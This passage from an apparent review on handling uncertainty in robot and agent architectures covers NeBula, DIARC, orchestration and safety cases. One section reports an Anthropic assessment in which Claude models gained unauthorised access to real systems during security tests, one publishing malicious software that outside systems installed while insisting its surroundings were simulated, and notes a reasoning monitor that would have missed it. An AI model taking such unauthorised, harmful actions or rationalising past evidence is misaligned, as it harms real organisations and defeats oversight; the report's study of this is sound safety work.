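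Rueß describes this as a unified and elegant way to represent an architecture's components, and sees it as suited to aleatoric uncertainty. If a program also draws the camera's accuracy at random, the robot can learn that accuracy from experience, which covers some epistemic uncertainty. But the program will never produce a ceramic bowl with a gold rim if the programmer included only metal and plastic as materials.

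Speed is the other main objection. If an observation has a one-in-a-million chance, the simple algorithm discards nearly every run. Better algorithms steer the runs towards explanations that fit the observation, and some train a neural network to guess them. This can make inference fast enough for a robot, but engineers then have to check the network for errors.

### NeBula underground

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, run by the US defence research agency, tested robots in mines, an unfinished power plant and an underground course that included cave sections. Teams had to find objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified and located to within 5 metres. In the early events, it could submit only 25 reports for 20 objects, so teams could not guess freely. One person supervised all of a team's robots, and radio contact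 rarely reached far beyond the entrance.

Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built an autonomy system called NeBula. In *NeBula*, Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2021) argue that robots are brittle largely because engineers design each part as if the others will work properly. NeBula instead maintains a shared "world belief", made up of probability distributions over the robot's position, the map, mission state and system health. Its planners use this belief and can choose actions that improve it, such as viewing an object from another angle.

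#### Position

NeBula runs several estimators of the robot's movement in parallel, using sources such as laser scans, cameras, radar and wheel rotation. It checks each estimator for signs of failure, restarts any that malfunction, and uses one that works. If the position estimate fails, the robot can switch to controlling only its velocity. If the velocity estimate fails too, the robot can stop.

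During a practice event in a Colorado mine in 2019, dust covered the cameras of a robot that could roll and fly. The robot landed safely using only its inertial sensors. At the first scored event, a drone flew for 43 seconds before poor lighting caused a critical error in its position estimate.

The 2021 version labelled each estimate only as good or bad, which discards much of the information a probability would carry. *An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that combines the estimates according to their quality.

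#### Terrain

NeBula combines the risks of collision, tipping over and losing grip into a single cost for each stretch of ground. It then compares paths by their conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst cases. It approximates the uncertainty with a bell curve, so the calculation is short. For the worst 10% of cases,

CVaR = average cost + 1.75 × standard deviation.

Suppose one path has an average cost of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their conditional values at risk (CVaRs) are 3.75 and 2.85, so the robot takes the second path although its average cost is higher. The local planner repeats its calculations 20 to 50 times a second. Modelling costs with a bell curve can understate a small chance of something very bad, such as a hidden drop.

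When a robot gets stuck, NeBula may accept more risk so that the robot can escape. On the competition courses, wheeled robots averaged 6.9 automatic recoveries and 0.2 critical failures per kilometre. Legged robots, which also climbed stairs, averaged 13.0 recoveries and 1.1 critical failures per kilometre. Given the distances covered, this is only about one critical failure for the wheeled robots and three for the legged robots, so the comparison is rough.

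#### Exploration

NeBula treats exploration as a POMDP and divides it between two planners. The local planner simulates possible paths on a detailed map of the robot's surroundings. It rewards paths that would reduce uncertainty about which areas the robot has searched, and penalises effort and risk. The global planner chooses which distant area to visit next. To handle large maps, it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so it assigns no value to gathering information later. Agha and colleagues accept this limitation because the local planner takes over once the robot arrives.

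Simulations compared NeBula's planner with two simpler ones. One looked for the best nearby viewpoint, and the other moved between the edges of the explored area. The viewpoint planner did well in a small subway station but got stuck in larger ones, and in a cave it drove into a pile of rocks. NeBula's planner covered more ground in a maze and in the cave. The comparison was fair in that all three planners could use NeBula's maps, but the maze and cave results average only two runs each.

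#### Results

| Run | Robots | Distance | Objects scored | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel event, 2019, first course | 4 | 2.57 km | 7 of 20 | 2nd for both courses together |
| Tunnel event, 2019, second course | 4 | 2.54 km | 4 of 20 | |
| Urban event, 2020, first course | 4 | 2.67 km | 7 of 20 | 1st for both courses together |
| Urban event, 2020, second course | 4 | 2.32 km | 9 of 20 | |
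| Lava tube, organised by the team | 1 | 0.4 km | 5 of 5 | None |
| Final, 2021, first preliminary run | 7 | 2.29 km | 1 of 20 | 7th |
| Final, 2021, second preliminary run | 5 | 1.63 km | 11 of 20 | 1st |
| Final, 2021, prize run | 7 | 1.05 km | 13 of 40 | 5th |

In the lava tube, a legged robot completed whole runs without human intervention, covering about 400 metres on average. It stopped only when it had explored everything it could reach.

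The second preliminary run of the final shows why robots need to share what they find. One robot lost contact and then fell, with 22 unsent messages about possible objects. Another robot approached it, collected some of the data and relayed 10 of the messages to the base station.

Another team won the challenge, as *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) recounts. Agha and colleagues attribute CoSTAR's fifth place in the prize run to faults in the robots' own locomotion systems, and its score of one point in the first preliminary run to a camera failure. They say pandemic restrictions limited their access to the robots, so they had not integrated the hardware well enough. The competition ranked complete teams, so these placings do not prove that planning with uncertainty works better or worse.

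### DIARC and the dancing robot

Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University develops DIARC, an architecture for robots that take spoken instructions. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) extends it so that a robot can answer questions about its chances of success before, during and after a task.

DIARC stores each action as a script that lists the steps, the conditions that must hold before and during the action, and the expected result. Frasca and colleagues added a probability of success to the script. As the robot works, DIARC builds a tree of the steps it has taken and plans to take, along with the reason each one succeeded or failed. The robot can search this tree to answer questions.

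The demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid robot, performing a dance of seven arm and head movements. Before the dance, the robot described the steps and gave its chance of success as 0.9. When an instructor paused it partway through, it correctly named the previous, current and next steps. After finishing, it gave its chance of success as 0.91667.

The update is consistent with a simple average in which the initial 0.9 counts as five earlier attempts:

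(0.9 × 5 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.91667.

Under that rule, a failure would have lowered the estimate to 4.5/6, or 0.75. The researchers had entered the 0.9 themselves, so the demonstration shows that the robot can store, update and report a probability, but not that the probability is accurate.

When an action has no record, DIARC estimates its probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and it assigns 0.5 to any unfamiliar basic movement. If six steps each have a probability of 0.98 and the seventh is a new movement, the estimate is 0.44, however easy that movement is. Multiplying also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently.

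Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate ignores the surroundings, so picking up a bowl gets the same probability whether the counter is clear or cluttered. The estimate also continues to cover the whole action during a task, including steps already completed. They suggest simulating an action many times to estimate its chances in a new setting, which would require accurate models of the objects involved.

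NeBula represents uncertainty about the state of the world with probability distributions, while this version of DIARC attaches probabilities to actions and stores beliefs about the world as statements that are true or false. A kitchen robot running DIARC could report a 90% chance of heating a meal successfully, but the statement that the bowl is plastic would have no probability. In simulation, a later system described in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) fills DIARC's store of beliefs from the internal states of a learned robot model.

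### CoreSense and robots that model their own understanding

According to the European project CoreSense, autonomous robots are unreliable in open environments because they do not understand what is going on or what part they play in it, and machine learning alone does not address this well.

In 2007, Ricardo Sanz, who coordinates the project, and his colleagues defined a cognitive system as one that uses models of other systems when it interacts with them. Nolte and colleagues extend this definition to metacognition, which requires a system to use a model of itself to regulate itself.

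The kitchen robot's self-model might record that it identifies materials with its camera, that the camera needs a clear view, and that weighing a bowl can sometimes replace looking at it. When steam covers the lens, the robot could use this information to work out which jobs are affected and which other method to use. A low confidence score would reveal the problem but not the other method. However, a self-model can also be wrong or incomplete.

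CoreSense aimed to produce formal theories of understanding and awareness, along with reusable software based on them. It also planned three demonstrations: making teams of drones more resilient, manufacturing robots more flexible, and social robots better aligned with people. These aims are not evidence that its approach works. A successful demonstration would show that a robot with such a self-model can do the job, but to find out whether the self-model helps, engineers would also have to run the same robot without it.

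### How strong the evidence is

Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered information on more than 900 practical projects that used the 84 architectures, but deliberately avoided judging which approach was best. They also mention that Laird and colleagues compared the structure of ACT-R, Soar and Sigma and how they model core abilities. That comparison led to a proposed "Standard Model of the Mind", but agreement on structure does not show that a robot built that way will fail less often.

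Nolte and colleagues found no shared standards or benchmarks for metacognitive architectures. They also found that many developers kept reinventing the same mechanisms because they took ideas directly from human psychology instead of building on earlier systems. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner see a similar problem in robotics, where engineers often combine components by trial and error. They want formal models of architectures that other groups can run, analyse and compare.

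In *Cognitive Robotics*, a report on a 2022 seminar, Heintz, Lakemeyer and McIlraith wrote that the field was still "far away from creating truly cognitive robots". Participants discussed benchmark problems that could show whether explicit knowledge and reasoning help a robot.

Of these studies, NeBula's planner tests come closest to a controlled comparison, because they changed one part and kept the maps the same. A comparison of whole architectures would need to give each one the same robot, sensors, learned models and tasks, and a similar amount of engineering effort. It should also include a version of each architecture that discards its uncertainty estimates, to help show whether a better result comes from using those estimates or from better planning or perception.

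Such a test would need many trials, whereas NeBula's table has only eight rows and the Nao danced once. If one architecture completed 90% of kitchen jobs and another 95%, engineers would need about 435 independent jobs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

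## Building uncertainty into systems that run on foundation models

Builders of current agents and robots usually start with a foundation model and add memory, tools and controllers. These additions determine what information about uncertainty reaches the component that carries out actions. Neither the text from a language model nor the movements from a control model have to include a probability.

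### Agents with memory and tools

In 2023, Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a common description of agents built on language models in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA). It takes working memory, long-term memory and the decision cycle from older architectures such as Soar. Long-term memory holds past experiences, facts and skills. The agent can act on the outside world by using a tool, moving a robot or talking to a person. It can also retrieve a memory, reason, or write new information into long-term memory. In each decision cycle, it proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

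CoALA describes where information goes, but leaves builders to decide whether to store a confidence level with it. Suppose the kitchen agent sees a blurred picture and is 60% confident that the blue bowl is plastic. It saves the note "the blue bowl is plastic" without the confidence level, and a week later it retrieves the note and treats it as a fact. Lin and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem, along with notes that go out of date but still look relevant. If the note is wrong and several agents share the memory, they can all make the same mistake. Saving the confidence level, evidence and date with each note would help, but few researchers have studied this. Of the 31 papers involving memory in Lin and colleagues' collection of 120, only 4 were about memory alone.

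Tool use can also hide errors. If the agent looks up the wrong bowl in a product database, it gets a valid record with no sign that the query was wrong. Other errors occur before any reasoning starts. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots may correctly decide to press "Cancel" but misidentify the button. Lin and colleagues recommend separate estimates for these two kinds of uncertainty, because an estimator that examines only the reasoning can give high confidence even when the premise is false. Agents that write code have an advantage because they can check part of their work by running a program.

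### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

A large model that interprets language and images is usually too slow to control a moving arm directly, so many builders have it direct a smaller, faster control model. In SayCan, an early design of this kind, a language model scores how relevant each of the robot's skills is to the instruction. A second model scores how likely each skill is to succeed from the robot's current position, and the robot multiplies the two scores.

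Suppose picking up the bowl scores 0.6 for relevance and 0.3 for success, and opening the microwave scores 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.18 and 0.36, so the robot opens the microwave first. However, the product doesn't show which of the two scores is low. A skill that scores 0.2 for relevance and 0.9 for success would also get 0.18. The robot should drop that skill, but it could make picking up the bowl easier by moving closer.

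In newer designs, the levels often learn their own way of communicating. In January 2026, the robot maker Figure described Helix 02, a three-level control system for humanoid robots. The top level interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle level turns the top level's output and the sensor readings into target positions for the joints, 200 times a second. The lowest level moves the joints towards those targets and keeps the robot balanced, 1,000 times a second. The table shows how the two-bowl job passes through such a system. The last column is inferred from the form of each signal.

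| Boundary | What crosses it | What does not cross in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to top level | Words and camera images | Which bowl the owner has in mind |
| Top level to middle level | Numbers whose meaning the networks learned in training | How likely the chosen bowl is to be the right one, or to be plastic |
| Middle level to lowest level | Target joint positions | How likely the grip is to hold |

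The learned numbers may encode some uncertainty, and the middle level may respond to it, for instance by moving the robot more slowly. But before engineers could set a threshold on that uncertainty, they would have to train a detector to read it from the internal signals, as SAFE does. A detector can't do this at the last boundary, because a secure grip and a guess can have the same target position.

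*Robots that Know What They Do Not Know* (Kantaros, 2025) describes an architecture that handles uncertainty explicitly at each stage. A language model translates the user's instruction into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "never start the microwave while metal is inside". Conformal prediction measures the uncertainty of the translation. If the uncertainty exceeds a limit the user has chosen, the robot consults other language models and then, if necessary, a person. A planner works out how to satisfy the formula while allowing for uncertainty in perception, and can collect more sensor data before it continues.

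The robot's uncertainty about its translation of an instruction still seems to be lost before planning. Once the robot accepts a translation, the planner works from a fixed formula, so nothing prompts it to check for signs that the instruction was mistranslated. If 5% of translations are wrong and the planner fails on at most 10% of jobs, at least 85% of jobs go as the owner intended. That figure is an average over many jobs, so the robot can't use it to tell which instructions it has mistranslated.

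### Separate modules or one trained system

Engineers can inspect a design like Kantaros's one module at a time. If the robot heats the wrong bowl, they can read the formula to find out whether the error came from the translation or the plan. They can also put a rule about metal in the planner and a limit on force in the controller.

Sinha and colleagues point out that the modules may still fit together badly because they represent things differently or run at different speeds. If a planner updates eight times a second, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 12.5 cm between updates. A controller that relies on the last update may steer the robot's arm into space the hand has just entered.

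Training a single system from end to end removes the boundaries that engineers set by hand. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn perception and movement together, and world-action models also learn to predict what the robot will observe after it acts. A learned interface can preserve information that engineers would not have thought to pass on, but it is hard to inspect. Sinha and colleagues consider it an open question whether such systems can learn interfaces that stay reliable in new situations.

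In either design, a readable plan can mislead an inspector. A robot may write a sensible plan to heat the plastic bowl and then pick up the metal one, or it may pick up the right bowl for the wrong reason. An inspector needs to compare the plan with what the robot does.

#### Deep networks as one tool among several

In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025), Sridharan argues that robots need more than a better way to connect neural networks. A robot has to decide with incomplete knowledge, learn from few examples, revise what it knows quickly and explain itself. Deep networks predict very well on well-defined tasks, but they need a lot of data and computing power, are opaque, and may make arbitrary decisions in new situations. Sridharan thinks that adding logic to a network, or turning a language model into an agent, still leaves the system poorly suited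 to these needs because the builder has already committed to one narrow way of representing the world.

The essay proposes three sets of principles instead:

- The robot describes the world at several linked levels of detail. It might use logic to plan "take the bowl to the microwave", then expand each step and reason with probabilities only about the parts that matter.
- It uses simple decision rules where they work. A fast-and-frugal tree, for example, asks a short series of yes-or-no questions, and an answer at any point can settle the decision.
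- It learns when its existing knowledge gives no answer or a wrong one, then adds what it has learned to that knowledge.

In one experiment, agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates used fast-and-frugal trees to predict what those teammates would do. The agents learned from 5,000 examples and outperformed leading methods, which typically use several hundred thousand. In another system, a language model predicted upcoming household tasks, and a conventional planner worked out how to do them. This combination did better than either a foundation model or knowledge-based planning alone. Most of the essay's evidence comes from Sridharan's own systems, so it would be more convincing if other groups had tested the same designs on robots that run on current foundation models.

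Somebody has to supply much of the knowledge a robot starts with. As Sinha and colleagues argue, engineers can't list every common-sense hazard. A foundation model has learned about many that they wouldn't think to write down. A robot can also learn missing rules from experience, but it should not have to learn about dangers such as fire by causing them.

Sridharan's household system is partly consistent with this reply, since it relies on a language model for its predictions. The remaining disagreement is largely about which part of a system should control the final decision. For the two bowls, it seems sensible to use a foundation model to list what could go wrong, and a simple rule that engineers can inspect to determine whether the microwave may start.

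### An orchestrator that keeps track of probabilities

An orchestrator is the part of an agent system that decides which model or tool to call next and when to stop. *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orchestrator should hold explicit probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem.

In this proposal, language models and tools can remain black boxes that send ordinary messages, and the orchestrator learns from past jobs how much evidence each kind of message provides. Lin and colleagues' summary of the proposal describes a more demanding system, in which every component passes on a probability distribution for the orchestrator to combine.

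Papamarkou and colleagues do not want to rely on a language model's word probabilities for this purpose, partly because these also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model can assign high probability to its words even when the outcome of the task is uncertain. The paper also cites experiments in which language models' predictions broke rules that a Bayesian reasoner would follow as evidence arrived.

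#### How the update works

For each possible outcome y, the orchestrator calculates

new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × [q(y | message) / p₀(y)]^α.

Here q is the probability of the outcome after such a message, estimated from past jobs, and p₀ is its probability before any messages. The weight α reduces the influence of a source that is unreliable or repeats what others have reported. The orchestrator then rescales the results, as a Bayesian filter does.

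Suppose half of an agent's code drafts pass all their tests. In the past, 80% passed when a safety checker found no problem, and 90% passed when a reviewing model approved them. At full weight, these two results multiply the odds of passing by 4 and 9, giving odds of 36 to 1 and a 2.7% chance of failure. But if the checker and the reviewer run on the same language model, they may miss the same mistakes. Giving the reviewer a weight of 0.5 reduces its factor from 9 to its square root, 3. The odds become 12 to 1, and the chance of failure rises to 7.7%.

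If releasing a faulty draft has a penalty of 100 and running the tests has a penalty of 5, the orchestrator should release the draft when the risk of a fault is 2.7% but run the tests when it is 7.7%. The decision therefore depends on how well engineers have estimated the overlap between the two sources.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting each agent's weight from its record. But in their formula, an agent's losses add up over all its past tasks, so an agent that the orchestrator often consults would get a lower weight than an equally good one that it rarely consults. Averaging the losses would fix this. Weights based on records also don't account for overlap between agents, because two copies of an accurate model would both earn high weights. To handle overlap, they recommend modelling shared errors explicitly or combining the agents' messages cautiously. One method that Lin and colleagues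 review tests whether an agent would have voted differently without reading the other agents' messages, and discounts its vote if so.

#### Objections and early steps

Papamarkou and colleagues report no experiments. They concede there is little evidence that lacking explicit probabilities makes prompt-controlled agents perform worse, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They expect explicit probabilities to help on longer tasks with higher stakes and more tools. Reinforcement learning is another alternative, since it can train an orchestrator to make good decisions without explicit beliefs.

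Sridharan's more basic objection is that probabilities may not describe uncertainty well when nobody knows the full range of possibilities. In one of Papamarkou and colleagues' examples, an orchestrator divides probability among three possible causes of a computer outage. If the real cause is a fourth, the three probabilities still add up to 1. An option for "something else", like the one in KnowNo, would help, but the orchestrator would have little data on what messages to expect in that case.

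In their collection, which ends on 9 July 2026, Lin and colleagues found no agent system that implements the whole proposal, though some implement parts of it. One uses a Bayesian network to estimate, from signals such as disagreement among sampled answers, which stage of a document-based question-answering system has probably failed.

*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to several cooperating agents. It takes the probability each agent assigned to its own answer and adjusts it for length, because longer answers get lower probabilities even when the model is equally confident in each token. If every token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer has a probability of 81% and a ten-token answer 35%. The method then uses the adjusted probability as one input for estimating the agent's chance of success,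 not as the estimate itself.

### Experiments with self-checks and explicit beliefs

Lin and colleagues tested one small part of such an orchestrator, a component that learns how to combine an agent's confidence scores. They used the chains of four unrelated questions mentioned earlier and counted a chain as successful only if Qwen2.5-32B answered all four correctly. The baseline multiplied the four stated confidences. The learned component was a logistic regression on simple summaries of those confidences, such as their average and minimum, fitted to chains with known outcomes. Each condition had 150 chains.

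| Questions | Chains that succeeded | Calibration error, product | Calibration error, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, one conversation | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| School mathematics, separate conversations | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| Trivia, one conversation | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| Trivia, separate conversations | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.175 |

The learned component reduced calibration error by more than 60% in every condition. It did so mainly by correcting overconfidence in individual answers, since it does not model dependence between them.

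In a related test on HotpotQA, estimators fitted to 25 labelled attempts usually had lower calibration error than the agent's own estimates, and those fitted to 200 almost always did. But the labels did not improve how well the scores ranked successes above failures. Engineers can therefore correct an agent's probabilities with little data, but they probably need a better signal to predict which attempts will fail.

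An agent's checks of its own work are a limited source of such signals. Studies reviewed by Lin and colleagues found that language models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and are better at repairing an error when shown where it is. An agent can also be overconfident that it needs a tool and underconfident in its final answer, or the reverse, so each kind of confidence needs its own threshold.

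Separate uncertainty estimates for an agent's stated beliefs and its actions can also show when the two diverge. One 2026 method treats a difference between these estimates as a warning sign. Another study found that the software around the model can cause this divergence, so engineers should repeat the check whenever they change that software.

Learning from outcomes looks more promising than self-checking. In the ALFWorld test described earlier, a controller trained on the outcomes of past interventions completed more tasks than one that predicted failure. But better estimates from the model may not address the main cause of failure. Another study in Lin and colleagues' review reported that outdated data, unclear handovers to people and delays between agents contributed more than model errors to several failures in safety-critical deployments.

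### When an agent misjudges its whole situation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

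In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that this account relied too heavily on what the models said about their own beliefs.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether its surroundings were real.

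#### Stated beliefs that changed with the context

Anthropic also replayed the run, stopping at various points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model answered that they might up to 88% of the time. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though there was more evidence by then that the network was real.

Later in the run, the share jumped from almost zero to about 40% after the software condensed the agent's history to save space. A belief that exists only as text in working memory may therefore change when the software shortens that text. If an orchestrator stored the probability separately, engineers could at least detect such a jump and check whether new evidence justified it.

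#### Why a mistaken belief is only part of the explanation

In another experiment, Anthropic edited the record just before the model committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real, the model noted this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without them. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs.

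The model refrained from uploading the software by the original route only when it was explicitly told that the target was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. Anthropic therefore identifies two problems: biased reasoning about the evidence and a reckless willingness to continue.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed the exercise included the company. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but it continued in most replays.

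The threshold rule for acting under uncertainty shows why a better estimate would not have been enough. At one point Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing. If harming a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as failing an exercise, the model should continue only when that chance is below about 0.1%. Its lowered estimate of 1–2% was still at least ten times that threshold.

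#### Checks outside the agent's own reasoning

The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Engineers should therefore not expect a rule given at the start of a long job to keep its effect. A separate component that checks every action would not depend on how recently the agent received the rule.

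That component also needs its own access to the evidence. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably detected the behaviour. The test with separate copies suggests another check, having a fresh copy of the model judge the evidence without the agent's history. Engineers would first have to measure how often the fresh copy mistakes a simulated system for a real one. Isolation is the most direct safeguard, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

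In a simulated reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not establish how they would behave on a real network.

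## Showing that the remaining uncertainty is acceptable

No combination of estimators, monitors and rules reduces a robot's risk to zero, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In many industries, developers support that decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

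### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Developers define its terms, choose a strategy for supporting it and break it into smaller claims. They repeat this until evidence, such as a test result, can support each of the smallest claims directly. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The strategy is to deal with each hazard in turn, so low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection each have their own smaller claim.

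Hawkins recommends keeping this risk argument separate from the duties of the system's operators and from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the quality of the test tools. If developers mix the three, readers struggle to find the main argument.

Suppose the top claim for the kitchen robot is that, when it acts without asking, metal stays in a running microwave in at most one job in 10,000. Part of the case might look like this.

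| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| When the robot acts alone on a confidence of at least 99%, it wrongly treats a bowl as microwave-safe in at most 1% of jobs | 300 independent jobs of this kind with no errors | Service records with 8 errors in 200 such jobs |
| If metal gets in, a spark sensor cuts the power in at least 99% of cases | 300 independent tests with metal objects and no failures | A metal object whose sparks the sensor misses |
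| The robot asks or stops when its confidence is below 99% | Inspection of the rule, and tests with doubtful bowls | A software fault that bypasses the rule |

The first claim rests on calibrated confidence. Together, the first two claims limit the risk to at most 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. Each 1% limit has 95% statistical confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

The multiplication is valid only if the metal objects in the sensor tests resemble the ones the robot misjudges. The ceramic bowl with a gold rim may differ from the tested objects, because its rim could spark too weakly for the sensor to detect. If the robot's errors were all of this kind and the sensor caught only half of them, the risk could be as high as 0.5%, fifty times the target.

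### Doubts about the argument

The gold rim is a defeater, a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as the 8 errors in 200 jobs. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and there would be one if the 300 test jobs had used only 40 different bowls. An undercutting defeater, such as the gold rim, is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.

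Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers must refute a defeater, change the argument, or change the system. Until they do, the claim the defeater affects and every claim above it are unsupported. One unresolved doubt about gold rims would therefore leave the kitchen robot's top claim unsupported, however good the other evidence is.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater. A card for the gold rim would list who raised the doubt, which claim and software version it affects, what engineers did about it, what risk remains and what should prompt another review. The researchers based the format on 46 papers and tried it on two case studies, but have not yet tested it with users.

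Some researchers go further and calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results in practice. A list of open defeaters is probably more useful to an assessor than a single percentage.

### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

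Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that its robot is safe will tend to collect supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. The problem is worse if the team writes the case after finishing the design, when changes are expensive.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was essentially a paperwork exercise and "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft, which suggests that the fault lay in how people used the method.

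The usual response is to make searching for defeaters part of building the assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for developers to build counterclaims and whole countercases. Hawkins has them look for challenges after each round of breaking down claims, before going further, and adds independent review. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby and colleagues, who say that a systematic search "may be an effective way" to counteract the bias.

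Requiring a team to search for defeaters may also not be enough to prevent confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep a safety case free of the bias. *Safety Cases*, by the safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, accepts the objection as credible and calls the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. It adds that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. A team can also satisfy the requirement by listing weak defeaters that it knows how to refute. It seems sensible to give the search to people who did not design the robot.

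### How much clean tests can show

The 300 jobs in the table come from a short calculation. If a robot fails at rate p and its trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is therefore about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, the robot would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without failing. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what engineers believed beforehand.

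The table shows how long a fleet of 1,000 robots, each doing ten jobs a day, would take to collect the evidence.

| Target failure rate | Clean jobs needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | More than 800 years |

The last row is the example target that Rueß gives for hazardous behaviour. A single failure raises all these numbers by more than half. For the 1% target, engineers would then need about 473 runs instead of 299.

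Laboratory tests are much smaller. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that researchers often evaluate a robot arm on 10 to 60 trials. Even with no failures, 10 trials only support an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and 60 trials support a bound of 5%.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 jobs took place in 30 kitchens, and in any one kitchen the robot either always succeeds or always fails. Ten jobs in the same kitchen then provide no more evidence than one, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models this kind of dependence. When the model allowed for some doubt about independence, a longer record without failures at first raised confidence but eventually lowered it, because an unreliable system can also go a long time without failing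 if conditions stay easy.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a robot before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Few people can justify a particular distribution, and an arbitrary choice can determine the answer if the tests produce no failures.

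Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version of Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a limit p is at least

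θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the kitchen robot's goal is one error in 10,000 jobs and engineers want 95% confidence in a limit of 1%.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean jobs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 10% | 517 |

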